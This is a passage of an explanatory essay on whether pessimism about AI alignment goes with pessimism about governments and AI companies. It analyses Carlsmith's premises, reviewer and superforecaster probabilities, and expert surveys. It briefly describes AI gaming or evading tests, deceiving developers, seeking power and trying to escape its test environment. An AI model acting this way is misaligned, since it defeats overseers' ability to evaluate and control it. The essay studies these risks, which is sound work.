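# Why pessimism about AI alignment goes with pessimism about governments and AI companies

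## What are the two beliefs, and how could they come apart?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how hard that work will be once systems become far more capable than humans. They also disagree about whether governments and AI companies will see the danger coming, hold back when they need to, pass sensible laws and fix problems that arise. Settling one disagreement would not settle the other, because the first is about machines and the second is about organizations. Even so, people who are pessimistic about alignment often seem to be pessimistic about governments and companies too, and optimists about one are often optimists about the other. They may have good reasons for this, but it may also come from their temperament, their politics or the people around them.

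### Alignment and its difficulty

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), recounts a small example of failed alignment. Researchers wanted a simulated agent to keep tomatoes watered, but they rewarded it for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes in view. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

Not every AI failure is a case of misalignment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts unintended behavior as misaligned only when it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a stock is not misaligned, since it had the right goal. Misaligned behavior is usually competent. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

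Technical difficulty here means how much time, skill and care it would take to align very capable AI, whoever does the work. A technical pessimist thinks it is high and a technical optimist thinks it is low. Carlsmith gives reasons to expect more trouble than with ordinary technology. Engineers design a bridge part by part from principles they understand, but machine-learning developers set up a training process that produces a system whose inner workings they understand poorly. Mistakes may also be harder to contain, because a capable system could copy itself and spread like an escaped virus, whereas a crashed plane stays where it fell.

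The remaining reason is that a system with the wrong goals may have an incentive to look safe during testing. A crude version of this has happened in simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast some digital organisms replicated, so his program measured each new mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stop replicating there. Ofria then randomized the test inputs, and the organisms evolved to perform replication-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. Selection defeated both versions of the test without any planning by the organisms, which makes it easier to believe that a system able to plan could do the same.

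Technical optimists can reply that such examples come from very simple systems. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes instructions too literally. It is weaker evidence about what a much more capable system would do with real power, because a system can understand what people want and still be motivated by something else, a possibility Carlsmith raised in 2021.

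### Institutional competence and its four parts

Institutional competence is how well governments and AI companies notice a danger, coordinate, regulate and correct mistakes. An institutional pessimist expects them to do this too poorly to handle the danger, while an institutional optimist expects them to do it well enough.

Carlsmith (2025) makes much the same distinction in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. The "problem profile" is the set of technical facts, which nobody can choose, that make alignment hard or easy. The "competence profile" is the range of problems, from easy to hard, that civilization would survive. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely, which represents progress on safety techniques, and a weak flashlight to find it with, which represents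 the ability to judge risk. They also need the self-control to stand still until the path is clear, which represents restraint in building more capable AI.

Carlsmith counts safety research, the lamp, as part of competence, though it looks like a technical matter. Both views are partly right. The amount of research alignment requires depends on the problem itself, but how much research gets funded and whether companies wait for the results depend on institutions.

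Dividing institutional competence into four parts helps with the arguments over governments and companies. One part is noticing the danger, which includes tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts and incident reports, and also whether the people in charge believe them. Another is coordination between rivals, which companies or countries need when each would prefer to be careful but fears falling behind.

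The next step is to make rules that address the danger, which is harder than passing rules of any kind. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a more recent essay, Carlsmith argues that an AI company taking a meaningful risk with human survival should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and wait for a neutral third party to certify it. Current law requires far less. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about regulation within one country, but more hopeful about it than about regulation between countries, because national governments already exist to solve this sort of problem. No equivalent body exists between countries, only treaties, export controls and inspectorates such as the International Atomic Energy Agency.

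The last part is correcting errors after an incident, for example by recalling a product or banning a practice. A strong correction can be a mistake. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and Carlsmith thinks this plausibly did more harm than good.

Climate change shows why it helps to separate noticing a problem from coordinating to solve it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the issue reached senior levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Scientists and governments noticed the problem reasonably well, but countries coordinated poorly, and more than thirty years later it was still getting worse. Someone who expects AI to go the same way is an institutional pessimist, but could consistently think that officials will understand the danger well.

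### Four possible futures

Alignment could turn out to be hard or easy, and institutions adequate or inadequate. All four combinations are internally consistent.

| | Institutions adequate | Institutions inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment hard** | Rivals hold back until research catches up | Rivals deploy systems that nobody can reliably control |
| **Alignment easy** | Ordinary engineering and regulation deal with the faults | AI systems do as they are told, and people use them badly |

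In both rows of the table, "adequate" means that institutions could handle a hard version of the problem. If it meant "good enough for whatever problem turns up", a harder problem would make the same institutions less adequate by definition, and the two beliefs would go together just because of the wording.

The combination that may sound least likely is a hard alignment problem with adequate institutions. In this scenario, tests show that the best available methods produce systems that deceive their developers, and the leading countries believe the tests and slow down. They may not need a world government to do this, as a toy example in Carlsmith's essay on restraint suggests. In the example, a country that builds superintelligence first runs a 50% risk of human extinction and otherwise gets to shape the world order. If its rival builds it first, the risk is 60% and the rival shapes the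 order. If both hold back, the eventual risk falls to 10% and the resulting order is somewhere between what the two would want.

If the rival is going to race, racing is the better choice because it carries a lower risk and offers a better prize. If the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk. If extinction is worth 0 and outright victory is worth 1, racing against a restrained rival is worth 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of the in-between order. Holding back is then better for any country that values that order at more than about 0.56. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate if the other does. Cooperation is much harder to sustain in the better-known prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. The numbers are invented, and mutual restraint depends on both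 governments believing them. A government that thinks the extinction risk is imaginary will race regardless, so in this future governments have to notice the risk before they can coordinate.

If the problem is hard and institutions are inadequate, the same test results come back, but somebody deploys the AI anyway. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and win wars if given the right rewards, but in some circumstances they would seize power for themselves. Many people would be wary of using them. A few would use them anyway and start beating their competitors in elections, markets and battles, so the story could end badly without anyone being stupid or wicked.

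If alignment is easy and institutions are adequate, AI would develop like other successful consumer technologies. A house-cleaning robot that kills the cat would not sell, so manufacturers would fix the flaw before launch, and regulators would catch most of the flaws that manufacturers missed.

The combination of an easy alignment problem and inadequate institutions gets less attention. In this case, ordinary training methods produce systems whose goals roughly match their developers'. Companies race, regulators focus on the wrong risks and treaty talks collapse, yet no AI system tries to take over, because none is inclined to. The institutions could not have handled a hard alignment problem, but they don't face one. The future could still be bad, since an obedient system is as useful to a would-be dictator as to anyone else. In the essay on restraint, Carlsmith lists concentration of power,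 bioweapons and mass unemployment among the AI risks other than alignment. Someone who expects this future can be very frightened of AI while thinking that alignment is nearly solved. Some people do hold mixed views like these.

Carlsmith calculates the overall chance of failure by multiplying the probability of each version of the problem by the chance of failing on it, then adding the results. Suppose there are only two versions, and the easy one never leads to loss of control. Someone who gives the hard version an 80% probability, but thinks institutions have only a 10% chance of failing on it, arrives at an 8% chance of losing control. Someone who gives the hard version 20% and failure on it 90% arrives at 18%. Reaching 72% takes pessimism about both, with 80% for the hard version and 90% for failure on it.

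### Carlsmith's six premises

Much of the usable data on whether the two beliefs go together comes from one argument, which Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It has six premises about the world by 2070. Carlsmith attached a credence to each, meaning the probability that a person gives to a claim. In plain words:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make plans with a realistic grasp of what power over people would get them (65%).
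2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build them so that they do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina (65%).
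5. Some of this power-seeking will scale up until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth (95%).

These multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, and said that plausible low and high inputs could put the original figure between about 1% and about 40%.

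Carlsmith gives each credence on the assumption that all the earlier premises are true. His 40% on the fifth premise is therefore his credence that AI systems will disempower humanity if they have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage. On these numbers, his overall credence that AI will disempower humanity is a little over 5%. Thorstad restates the six premises without the conditions, which makes them easier to read but turns the fifth into a different and much bolder claim.

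The third premise comes closest to measuring technical difficulty, and the fifth to measuring institutional competence, particularly the ability to correct errors after an incident. Both are imperfect measures, because whether a flawed system looks "attractive to deploy" depends partly on who is deciding and what pressure they are under, and whether damage scales up to disempowerment depends on how powerful the AI systems are as well as on how people respond. They are still useful because Carlsmith's reviewers gave their own probabilities for them.

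Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond human ability. Carlsmith does not assume a fast takeoff, but is more hopeful about the fifth premise if takeoff is slow. Takeoff speed could influence both beliefs, since a fast takeoff leaves less time for alignment research and for governments to act.

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt preventive action. For example, a laboratory might catch a system trying to break out of its test environment. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar disaster, so the fourth premise can come true only if people respond to them inadequately.

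### Two meanings of "going together"

Correlation across people means that people with a high credence in one claim tend to have a high credence in the other. Dependence within one person's beliefs means that learning one claim is true would change that person's credence in the other.

People who support abortion rights also tend to oppose the death penalty, but Grossmann, in *How we connect our political beliefs*, asks whether changing someone's mind about one would change it about the other. It might not. Brandt and Morgan (2022), in *Between-Person Methods Provide Limited Insight About Within-Person Belief Systems*, warn that a survey taken at a single moment can't separate differences between people from connections between one person's beliefs. So even if a survey about AI found that nearly every technical pessimist is also an institutional pessimist, it wouldn't show whether a convincing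 proof that alignment is easy would make any of them think better of governments.

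## Do the two beliefs go together in the available data?

Two groups have assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's premises. In one group, people who think alignment is hard also tend to think humanity would fail to recover from its mistakes, but in the other this tendency is weak. Both groups are small, and nobody asked either group directly about governments or AI companies.

### Carlsmith's reviewers

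Twelve people, mostly philosophers and researchers on AI risk, reviewed Carlsmith's 2021 report and gave probabilities for its premises. The table lists their probabilities for the third premise (alignment difficulty), the fourth (high-impact failures, meaning the trillion dollars of damage) and the fifth (disempowerment).

| Reviewer | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment |
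|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous 1 | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Lifland | 75% | 90% | 80% |
| Nanda | 70% | 63% | 64% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 80% | 50% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 20% |
| Wallace | 30% | 95% | 75% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 30% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Soares | 95%, for a reworded premise | no separate answer | no separate answer |
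| Anonymous 2 | no answer | over 80% | far below 1% |
| *Carlsmith* | *40%* | *65%* | *40%* |

The correlation coefficient, r, is the usual measure of how closely two sets of numbers go together. It is 1 if they rise together in a perfectly straight line, 0 if there is no linear trend, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The coefficients for both groups were calculated for this reference from the published probabilities.

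Among the ten reviewers who answered both questions, the correlation (r) between alignment difficulty and disempowerment is high, at about 0.81. Thorstad's two answers raise it because they are far below everyone else's, and without them it is about 0.68. Even if the ten reviewers had been picked at random, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.95. Without Thorstad's answers, the bottom of that range drops almost to zero.

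The calculation leaves out Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. He gave a single probability of 95% for existential catastrophe from deployed power-seeking systems, assuming only the first two premises. He is clearly very pessimistic about both alignment and what follows, so including him would probably have made the correlation a little stronger.

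The fourth premise is a rough check, because it also depends partly on how well people respond to warning shots. If technical pessimists distrust institutions in general, they should give this premise high probabilities too. On the whole they don't, since the correlation (r) between alignment difficulty and high-impact failures is only about 0.20.

Most of that weakness comes from one anonymous reviewer, who gave 80% for alignment difficulty but 10% for high-impact failures. This reviewer was optimistic that warning shots and feedback would lead people to fix problems before they became that large, but gave a 90% chance of disempowerment if they didn't. Without this reviewer, r rises to about 0.62, and it's hard to put much weight on r when one person in ten can change it that much.

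### What the disempowerment answers measure

Kokotajlo put the chance of disempowerment at 95%, partly because he doubted that civilization would respond adequately, which is a fairly pure form of institutional pessimism. Other reviewers focused on quite different factors. Aschenbrenner thought correction would be relatively easy unless AI improved explosively or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. His reasons included cybersecurity and control over computing power, which institutions would have to provide, but also competition among many powers and help from other AI systems. Levinstein wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AIs.

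Someone might give a low number because they expect governments to get the problem under control, or because they think the AI wouldn't be strong enough to win. Two people who agree completely about governments could therefore give very different answers.

Because the premises are conditional, Garfinkel's 30% for disempowerment can't simply reflect his view that alignment will probably be easy. If the reviewers all followed the instructions, the technical optimists among them were more hopeful about recovery even when they assumed they had been wrong about alignment, which is close to the pattern that needs explaining.

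However, people may not have followed the instructions very well. Someone who thinks alignment is easy and tries to imagine that it is hard may still imagine a fairly mild version of the problem. A technical pessimist imagines a severe one, and so expects recovery to be harder. The two beliefs would then appear to go together even if both people had the same opinion of governments.

### The superforecasters

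Superforecasters are selected for their unusually accurate records on short-term questions. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes a project in which the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of them to assess the same premises. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered on their own, and Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts. Each row below shows two different people, placed side by side only to save space.

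| No. | AI expert: alignment difficulty | AI expert: disempowerment | Non-expert: alignment difficulty | Non-expert: disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 0.1% | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 5% | 1% |
| 4 | 70% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 40% | 12% | 40% | 4% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 20% |
| 7 | 80% | 33% | 40% | 20% |
| 8 | 100% | 1% | no answer | under 0.5% |
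| 9 | 95% | 15% | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 49% | 29% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 11 | | | 20% | 10% |

For the 20 people who answered both questions, the correlation (r) is about 0.17. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.29 to 0.57, so these answers are compatible with a moderate link, no link or a weak link in the opposite direction. Without the AI expert who gave 70% to both, r falls to about 0.10. The correlation between alignment difficulty and high-impact failures is about −0.10, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a group of this size.

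Five reviewers put the chance that alignment would be hard at 65% or more, and all five put the chance of disempowerment at 50% or more. Six superforecasters put the chance that alignment would be hard at 70% or more, but only one of them put disempowerment above 33%. Another of the six was certain that alignment would be hard but thought there was a 1% chance that humanity would lose power for good, even after a trillion-dollar disaster.

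The gap between the two correlations is borderline statistically significant. If both groups had the same underlying correlation, a gap this large would turn up by chance about 4% of the time. Without Thorstad, the figure is about 16%, which researchers would not normally call significant. The test also assumes random samples and well-behaved data, and neither assumption holds here.

The superforecasters' correlation might be low for statistical reasons. Sixteen of the 20 put disempowerment at 30% or less, and a correlation is hard to detect when one of the two answers varies so little. Some answers also seem to contain random error, which usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. One forecaster's six probabilities multiply to about 0.4%, but the same person put the overall risk at 15%. Another's multiply to less than 0.01%, but that person put the overall risk at 5%.

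Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where the superforecasters and others who joined them could argue with each other and revise their answers. By May 2023 the group's medians had moved in opposite directions, rising from 50% to 58% for alignment difficulty and falling from 13.5% to 5% for disempowerment. Because the membership changed, this doesn't prove that any one person's answers moved in opposite directions.

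The final medians are very different from Carlsmith's own answers:

| Premise | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 58% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 25% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 40% |
| All six premises | 1% | 5% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment and far more optimistic about what would happen next. This is the best evidence in either set of answers that people can hold one belief without the other. But it compares one person with one group, and the 5% is ambiguous in the same way as the reviewers' answers.

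Carlsmith moved only a little toward the superforecasters' view. He didn't find their written arguments very persuasive, and it isn't clear how well a good record on short-term questions predicts accuracy on questions about 2070. The wording of the questions may also have affected their forecasts. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that the powerful systems in Carlsmith's first premise would be possible by 2070, but only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by then. The definitions differ, though perhaps not by enough to explain that gap.

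### Field's survey of AI experts

Most AI researchers are neither superforecasters nor specialists in AI risk. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, said how familiar they were with technical ideas, and chose when, if ever, they would like AGI to be built.

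The answers formed two clusters. People with a "controllable tool" view tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. People with an "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AIs to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field counted two beliefs as linked when their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so the threshold is low.

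The clusters also matched what people had read. Only 15% of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature, but it could just as well be that people who are already worried go and read it. Field also gave each participant one of four short passages, ranging from a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell to an ordinary magazine article, and none clearly changed people's minds.

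This is decent evidence that people's opinions about AI tend to go together, but none of the nine statements was about institutions. The closest was the one about turning AIs off, since that requires someone willing to do it. Somebody who disagreed might have been thinking of a machine that resists shutdown, or of a company that won't give up the revenue. Wanting AGI later is a preference and doesn't show whether someone expects governments to cope.

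One of the written answers fits neither cluster well. The respondent was asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk and replied that the most pressing danger was not evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". That sounds like institutional pessimism without much technical pessimism. Field can't say how common this combination is, because only about 10% of the 1,090 people who received the survey answered it, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

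### Skeptics and worriers in the same room

The most useful evidence comes from a study that collected forecasts about both alignment and policy from the same people. It followed a 2022 tournament in which specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts.

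To find out why, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants who knew the field well for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants wrote forecasts, argued online and had regular calls in which each person had to summarize the other's position. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project. The skeptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, although each side could describe the other's arguments well by the end.

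The written disagreements were about how soon very powerful AI would arrive, how likely it was to have goals that led it to kill everyone, how hard killing everyone would be, and whether society's response would be adequate. The Forecasting Research Institute's own summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, also lists society's response among the key drivers of the disagreement. The skeptics were therefore generally more optimistic about both the technology and the institutions. One concerned participant, under the alias Yael, expressed both pessimistic beliefs: "[A]lignment looks really hard, civilizational coordination also looks hard".

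Recruitment alone would have produced some of this pattern. The researchers looked for skeptics who put the risk of extinction below 1% and for concerned people likely to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, and a 10% chance that institutions would fail if it were, would put the overall risk at 5%, which is too high for one group and too low for the other. The same is true if the two numbers are swapped. Recruiting from the extremes leaves out many people with mixed views, so the beliefs will look more tightly linked among the participants than they are among people in general.

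The forecasts on specific questions are less tidy. These are the medians for several events by 2030:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| A theoretical solution to alignment that most people who have thought carefully about it accept | 5% | 5% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% |
| The US is implementing at least four of 12 proposed AI policies (ten-minute forecast) | 65% | 15% |
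| The US has formally implemented at least five of the same 12 (one-hour forecast) | 36% | 50% |
| An international AI safety body that includes the US and China | 25% | 15% |
| An enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown (one-hour forecast) | 25% | 1% |

The two groups agreed on the question closest to technical difficulty. That doesn't make the skeptics technical pessimists, because they expected to have much more time and so didn't need a solution by 2030. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

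More surprisingly, in most of the policy forecasts the people who were more worried about AI expected more government action. This is probably partly because they expected more alarming AI, which would give governments more to react to. They also thought it mattered which regulations governments adopted. The median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 21% whether or not the US required testing, but for five of the 12 proposed policies, the estimate was 18% if the US adopted them and about 28% if it didn't. Institutional pessimism in this group seems to have meant expecting governments to act but fall short, which pollsters would miss if they asked only whether there would be regulation.

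The two rows about the 12 policies are a reason not to read too much into any of these results. Implementing five policies is harder than implementing four, yet the skeptics' median forecast rose from 15% for four to 50% for five. Fewer people answered the quick version and the wording changed slightly, but the most likely explanation is that ten-minute forecasts aren't very reliable.

Some individuals didn't fit the pattern either. A skeptic under the alias Blake, who put the risk at about 0.2%, said on a call that existing safeguards didn't look sufficient and that better ones might not arrive in time. But Blake thought humans had a far stronger collective instinct for self-preservation than the other side supposed. The concerned participant on the call couldn't see how someone with these doubts about safeguards could put the risk so low. Blake did so partly because of a general belief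 that the world is too complicated for anyone's theory of catastrophe to come true.

The study also has a little evidence about whether one person's beliefs depend on each other. Six of the concerned participants lowered their risk estimates during the project, and three of them gave the political reaction to AI that spring as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because coordination and a slowdown now seemed more likely. Another had been quite pessimistic about AI without having thought much about what governments would do, and went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation. Good news about institutions made all three less worried overall, but in the comments that Rosenberg and colleagues quote, none of them says that alignment looks any easier.

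## Can alignment difficulty be judged without judging institutions?

People who call alignment hard often mean that it is too hard to solve in the time we'll have. That is partly a prediction about companies and governments, because they largely decide how much time there is and what anyone does with it. Someone who expects them to rush has a reason to call the problem hard even without a strong opinion about the technical facts. This overlap in meaning could explain some of the link between pessimism about alignment and pessimism about institutions.

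### Required effort and supplied effort

A simple model separates alignment difficulty from the quality of institutions. Difficulty is the amount of careful effort needed to align very capable AI. Institutions mostly affect how much of that effort people make before somebody deploys a dangerous system. Alignment fails if people make less effort than is needed.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree that alignment requires 1, 10 or 100 units of effort, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Ana expects the world to supply 5 units and Ben expects 50.

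| Required effort | Probability | Ana expects 5 units | Ben expects 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 30% | success | success |
| 10 units | 40% | failure | success |
| 100 units | 30% | failure | failure |
| **Chance of failure** | | **70%** | **30%** |

Ana and Ben disagree about institutions but not about the technical problem. Yet if a pollster asks how likely it is that alignment will prove too hard, Ana says 70% and Ben says 30%, which makes Ana look like a technical pessimist and Ben like a technical optimist. In a survey of a thousand people who each thought like Ana or Ben, technical and institutional pessimism would appear perfectly correlated.

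Carla gives the same 70% estimate as Ana even though she expects more effort, because she thinks alignment is harder. She expects 50 units of effort, as Ben does, but thinks there is a 70% chance that alignment requires 100. Ana's estimate would fall to 30% if the effort were 50 units instead of 5. Carla's already assumes 50 units, so it could only rise if the effort were 5.

Estimates of AI takeover risk can depend heavily on political will. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the risk under five levels of political will. The estimate was 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and 75% with almost no dedicated effort. In the three levels between these, the US government secures one to three years for safety work, a leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety, or a small team inside a company does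 what it can.

Under the model, Greenblatt's estimates imply roughly a 25% chance that alignment needs hardly any dedicated effort and a 7% chance that even ten years of serious effort would fail. In the remaining 68% of cases, the outcome depends on what people do. This reading is loose because the plans differ in more than the amount of effort, but it shows why readers can learn so little about technical difficulty from a single figure for takeover risk.

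The model also simplifies by treating effort as one quantity. Carlsmith uses a similar scale of "hardness", but warns that a strategy may work well on one version of the problem and badly on another. A thousand people working on the wrong approach might contribute almost nothing to solving the problem.

### How hard would alignment have to be?

Soares and Carlsmith argued about this in writing in 2021. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gave a 95% probability to a reworded version of the premise that alignment will be hard. He expected alignment to be too hard for anyone to finish between the time one team built a sufficiently capable system and the time somebody deployed one, but he didn't expect it to be a feat of "herculean difficulty" unlike anything people had done before.

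Soares then guessed why Carlsmith was more hopeful, and most of his guesses were about supply. Researchers might solve the problem before that window opened, but Soares thought their work was going badly. The window might be long, but he thought this would take more coordination than our civilization could manage. Developers might be careful enough to lengthen it without much coordination, but he expected their attitudes to stay about the same. Another guess, about required effort, was that alignment is easy enough to finish in a short window, which sounded to him like hoping that your code won't have any bugs.

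Soares also said he would give humanity much better odds if artificial general intelligence arrived after 2070. A later date gives people more time to prepare, so a good part of his pessimism must be about how much work people will get done in time. But he must also have thought the required effort was substantial. He doubted that stretching the final window from three months to three years would help nearly as much as good preparation beforehand. He also thought that making a system thoroughly deferential to humans would take a mastery of its inner workings that nobody was close to. He seems to think people could do the job, but not in a few hurried years.

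Carlsmith was more hopeful on both counts. He gave some probability to alignment being pretty easy, for example because systems might just do what their developers trained them to do. He also expected developers to spend years working with increasingly capable systems, learning from each one and getting more useful help from AI along the way, so they wouldn't have to build something extremely powerful and then stop everything while they work out how to control it.

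Some of that time would come from slow institutions. Carlsmith expected long delays between building a system and using it widely, mainly because of bureaucracy, regulation and fear of new technology. He cited self-driving cars and the slow adoption of electricity, and didn't claim that everyone would be especially responsible about alignment. A fairly incompetent society could therefore gain useful time by accident, although somebody would still have to use it well.

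They also disagreed about how the requirements combine. Soares offered an example in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. He gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he said weren't his own numbers, so the chance of getting all three is 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that humanity might not need all three, since a mediocre research community could still solve an easy version of the problem. The model supports Carlsmith on this point, because an easier problem needs less time and less skill. Multiplying the three probabilities makes sense only if even a fairly easy problem takes 20 years of competent work.

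Carlsmith thought that how easy alignment is and how well civilization responds are "pretty uncorrelated, in a metaphysical sense", meaning that the facts about machine learning don't make governments wiser or more foolish. If that's right, learning how much effort alignment requires wouldn't tell Ana much about how much effort governments and companies will make. It would still change her estimate of the chance of failure, which is what many people mean when they say how hard alignment is.

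### Attractive to whom?

The premise that comes closest to measuring technical difficulty has the same problem. It compares aligned systems with misaligned ones that Carlsmith describes as "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway". He discusses competition and deployment decisions mainly in a later chapter, but this clause already involves some of them.

Suppose a properly aligned system takes 10 units of effort to build, whether companies are careless or strict. A misaligned system that impresses a careless company takes 1 unit, and one that gets past a very strict company takes 8. If companies are careless, building the aligned system is ten times harder than building the misaligned system, and the premise is true. If they are very strict, it is only 25% harder, and the premise is probably false.

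The wording also requires an aligned system to behave well on all "the inputs they'd encounter if deployed", which depend on where its owners deploy it. A system that answers questions in a locked laboratory encounters fewer inputs that might lead it to misbehave than one that runs a bank. Carlsmith's report treats limiting a system's capabilities, controlling its circumstances and getting its objectives right as ways to keep it from seeking power. A cautious owner could do a good deal of the first two.

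Soares suspected that much of the disagreement about this premise came from the clause on attractiveness. He thought developers under pressure would talk themselves into using a system even if it didn't look very good. Carlsmith agreed that they probably had a background disagreement about this, and described Soares as more pessimistic about the world's competence. So Soares's 95% for a premise about alignment partly reflected his judgment of the people who would deploy the system.

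It's hard to tell how much this affected Carlsmith's other reviewers. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* told them that some claims were imprecise and asked only for a loose sense of their views, so some may have ignored the clause. The wording might have strengthened the link between the reviewers' answers, but it didn't produce a strong link in the superforecasters' answers.

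### Olah's scale of difficulty

Some people describe the difficulty of alignment by comparing it with past projects. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a well-known graph of opinions about alignment's difficulty on a scale with five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs. NP, and impossible. P vs. NP is the question in theoretical computer science of whether every problem whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. Mathematicians had failed to answer it for decades when Olah drew the graph.

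*How hard a problem is alignment* (2026), an essay signed "Roger", puts rough numbers on the scale. Roger got most of them by asking AI models for estimates, so they could easily be wrong by a large factor.

| Project | Rough effort in person-years |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines reasonably safe, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo program | 3.5 million |
| Solving P vs. NP | 6,000–60,000 |
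| Alignment and AI safety work so far | 3,600–27,000 |

P vs. NP is higher on Olah's scale than Apollo, although it might take far less work. The US government could speed up the Moon landing by hiring hundreds of thousands of people, but few people can work on P vs. NP, and a bigger budget wouldn't produce the missing idea. If alignment is like that, adding more researchers might barely increase the number who can contribute. Competent institutions could still help by holding back AI development while someone looks for the idea.

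Roger guesses that alignment is between the steam engine and Apollo in difficulty, and that researchers have done about 10% of the work, or perhaps 20% if the more routine parts are excluded. If they have put in 10,000 person-years so far, which is a middle estimate, 10% would imply a total of about 100,000.

Roger then asks separately whether anyone will finish in time. If the field keeps growing by 20% a year, after five years it will have done about two and a half times as much work, or 25% or 50% of the total. If it grows by 50% a year, it will have done 40% or 80%. The total is the same in both cases, but the growth rate depends on funders, universities and companies. Someone in the middle of Olah's scale can therefore still be pessimistic about finishing in time.

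The steam engine is a slightly misleading example of an easy problem, because engineers had two centuries to make it safe and learned from many explosions. Doing the same amount of work in five years would have required funding for 3,000 to 6,000 people working full time.

### Could humanity fail at the easy version?

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, used Olah's scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) to explain why he was still worried. He thought most current models were pretty well aligned, and that the problem would be at the trivial or steam-engine level if the only remaining job were to train away bad behavior that people can easily detect. He didn't expect humanity to fail at a problem that easy, though he said failure was possible and would be embarrassing.

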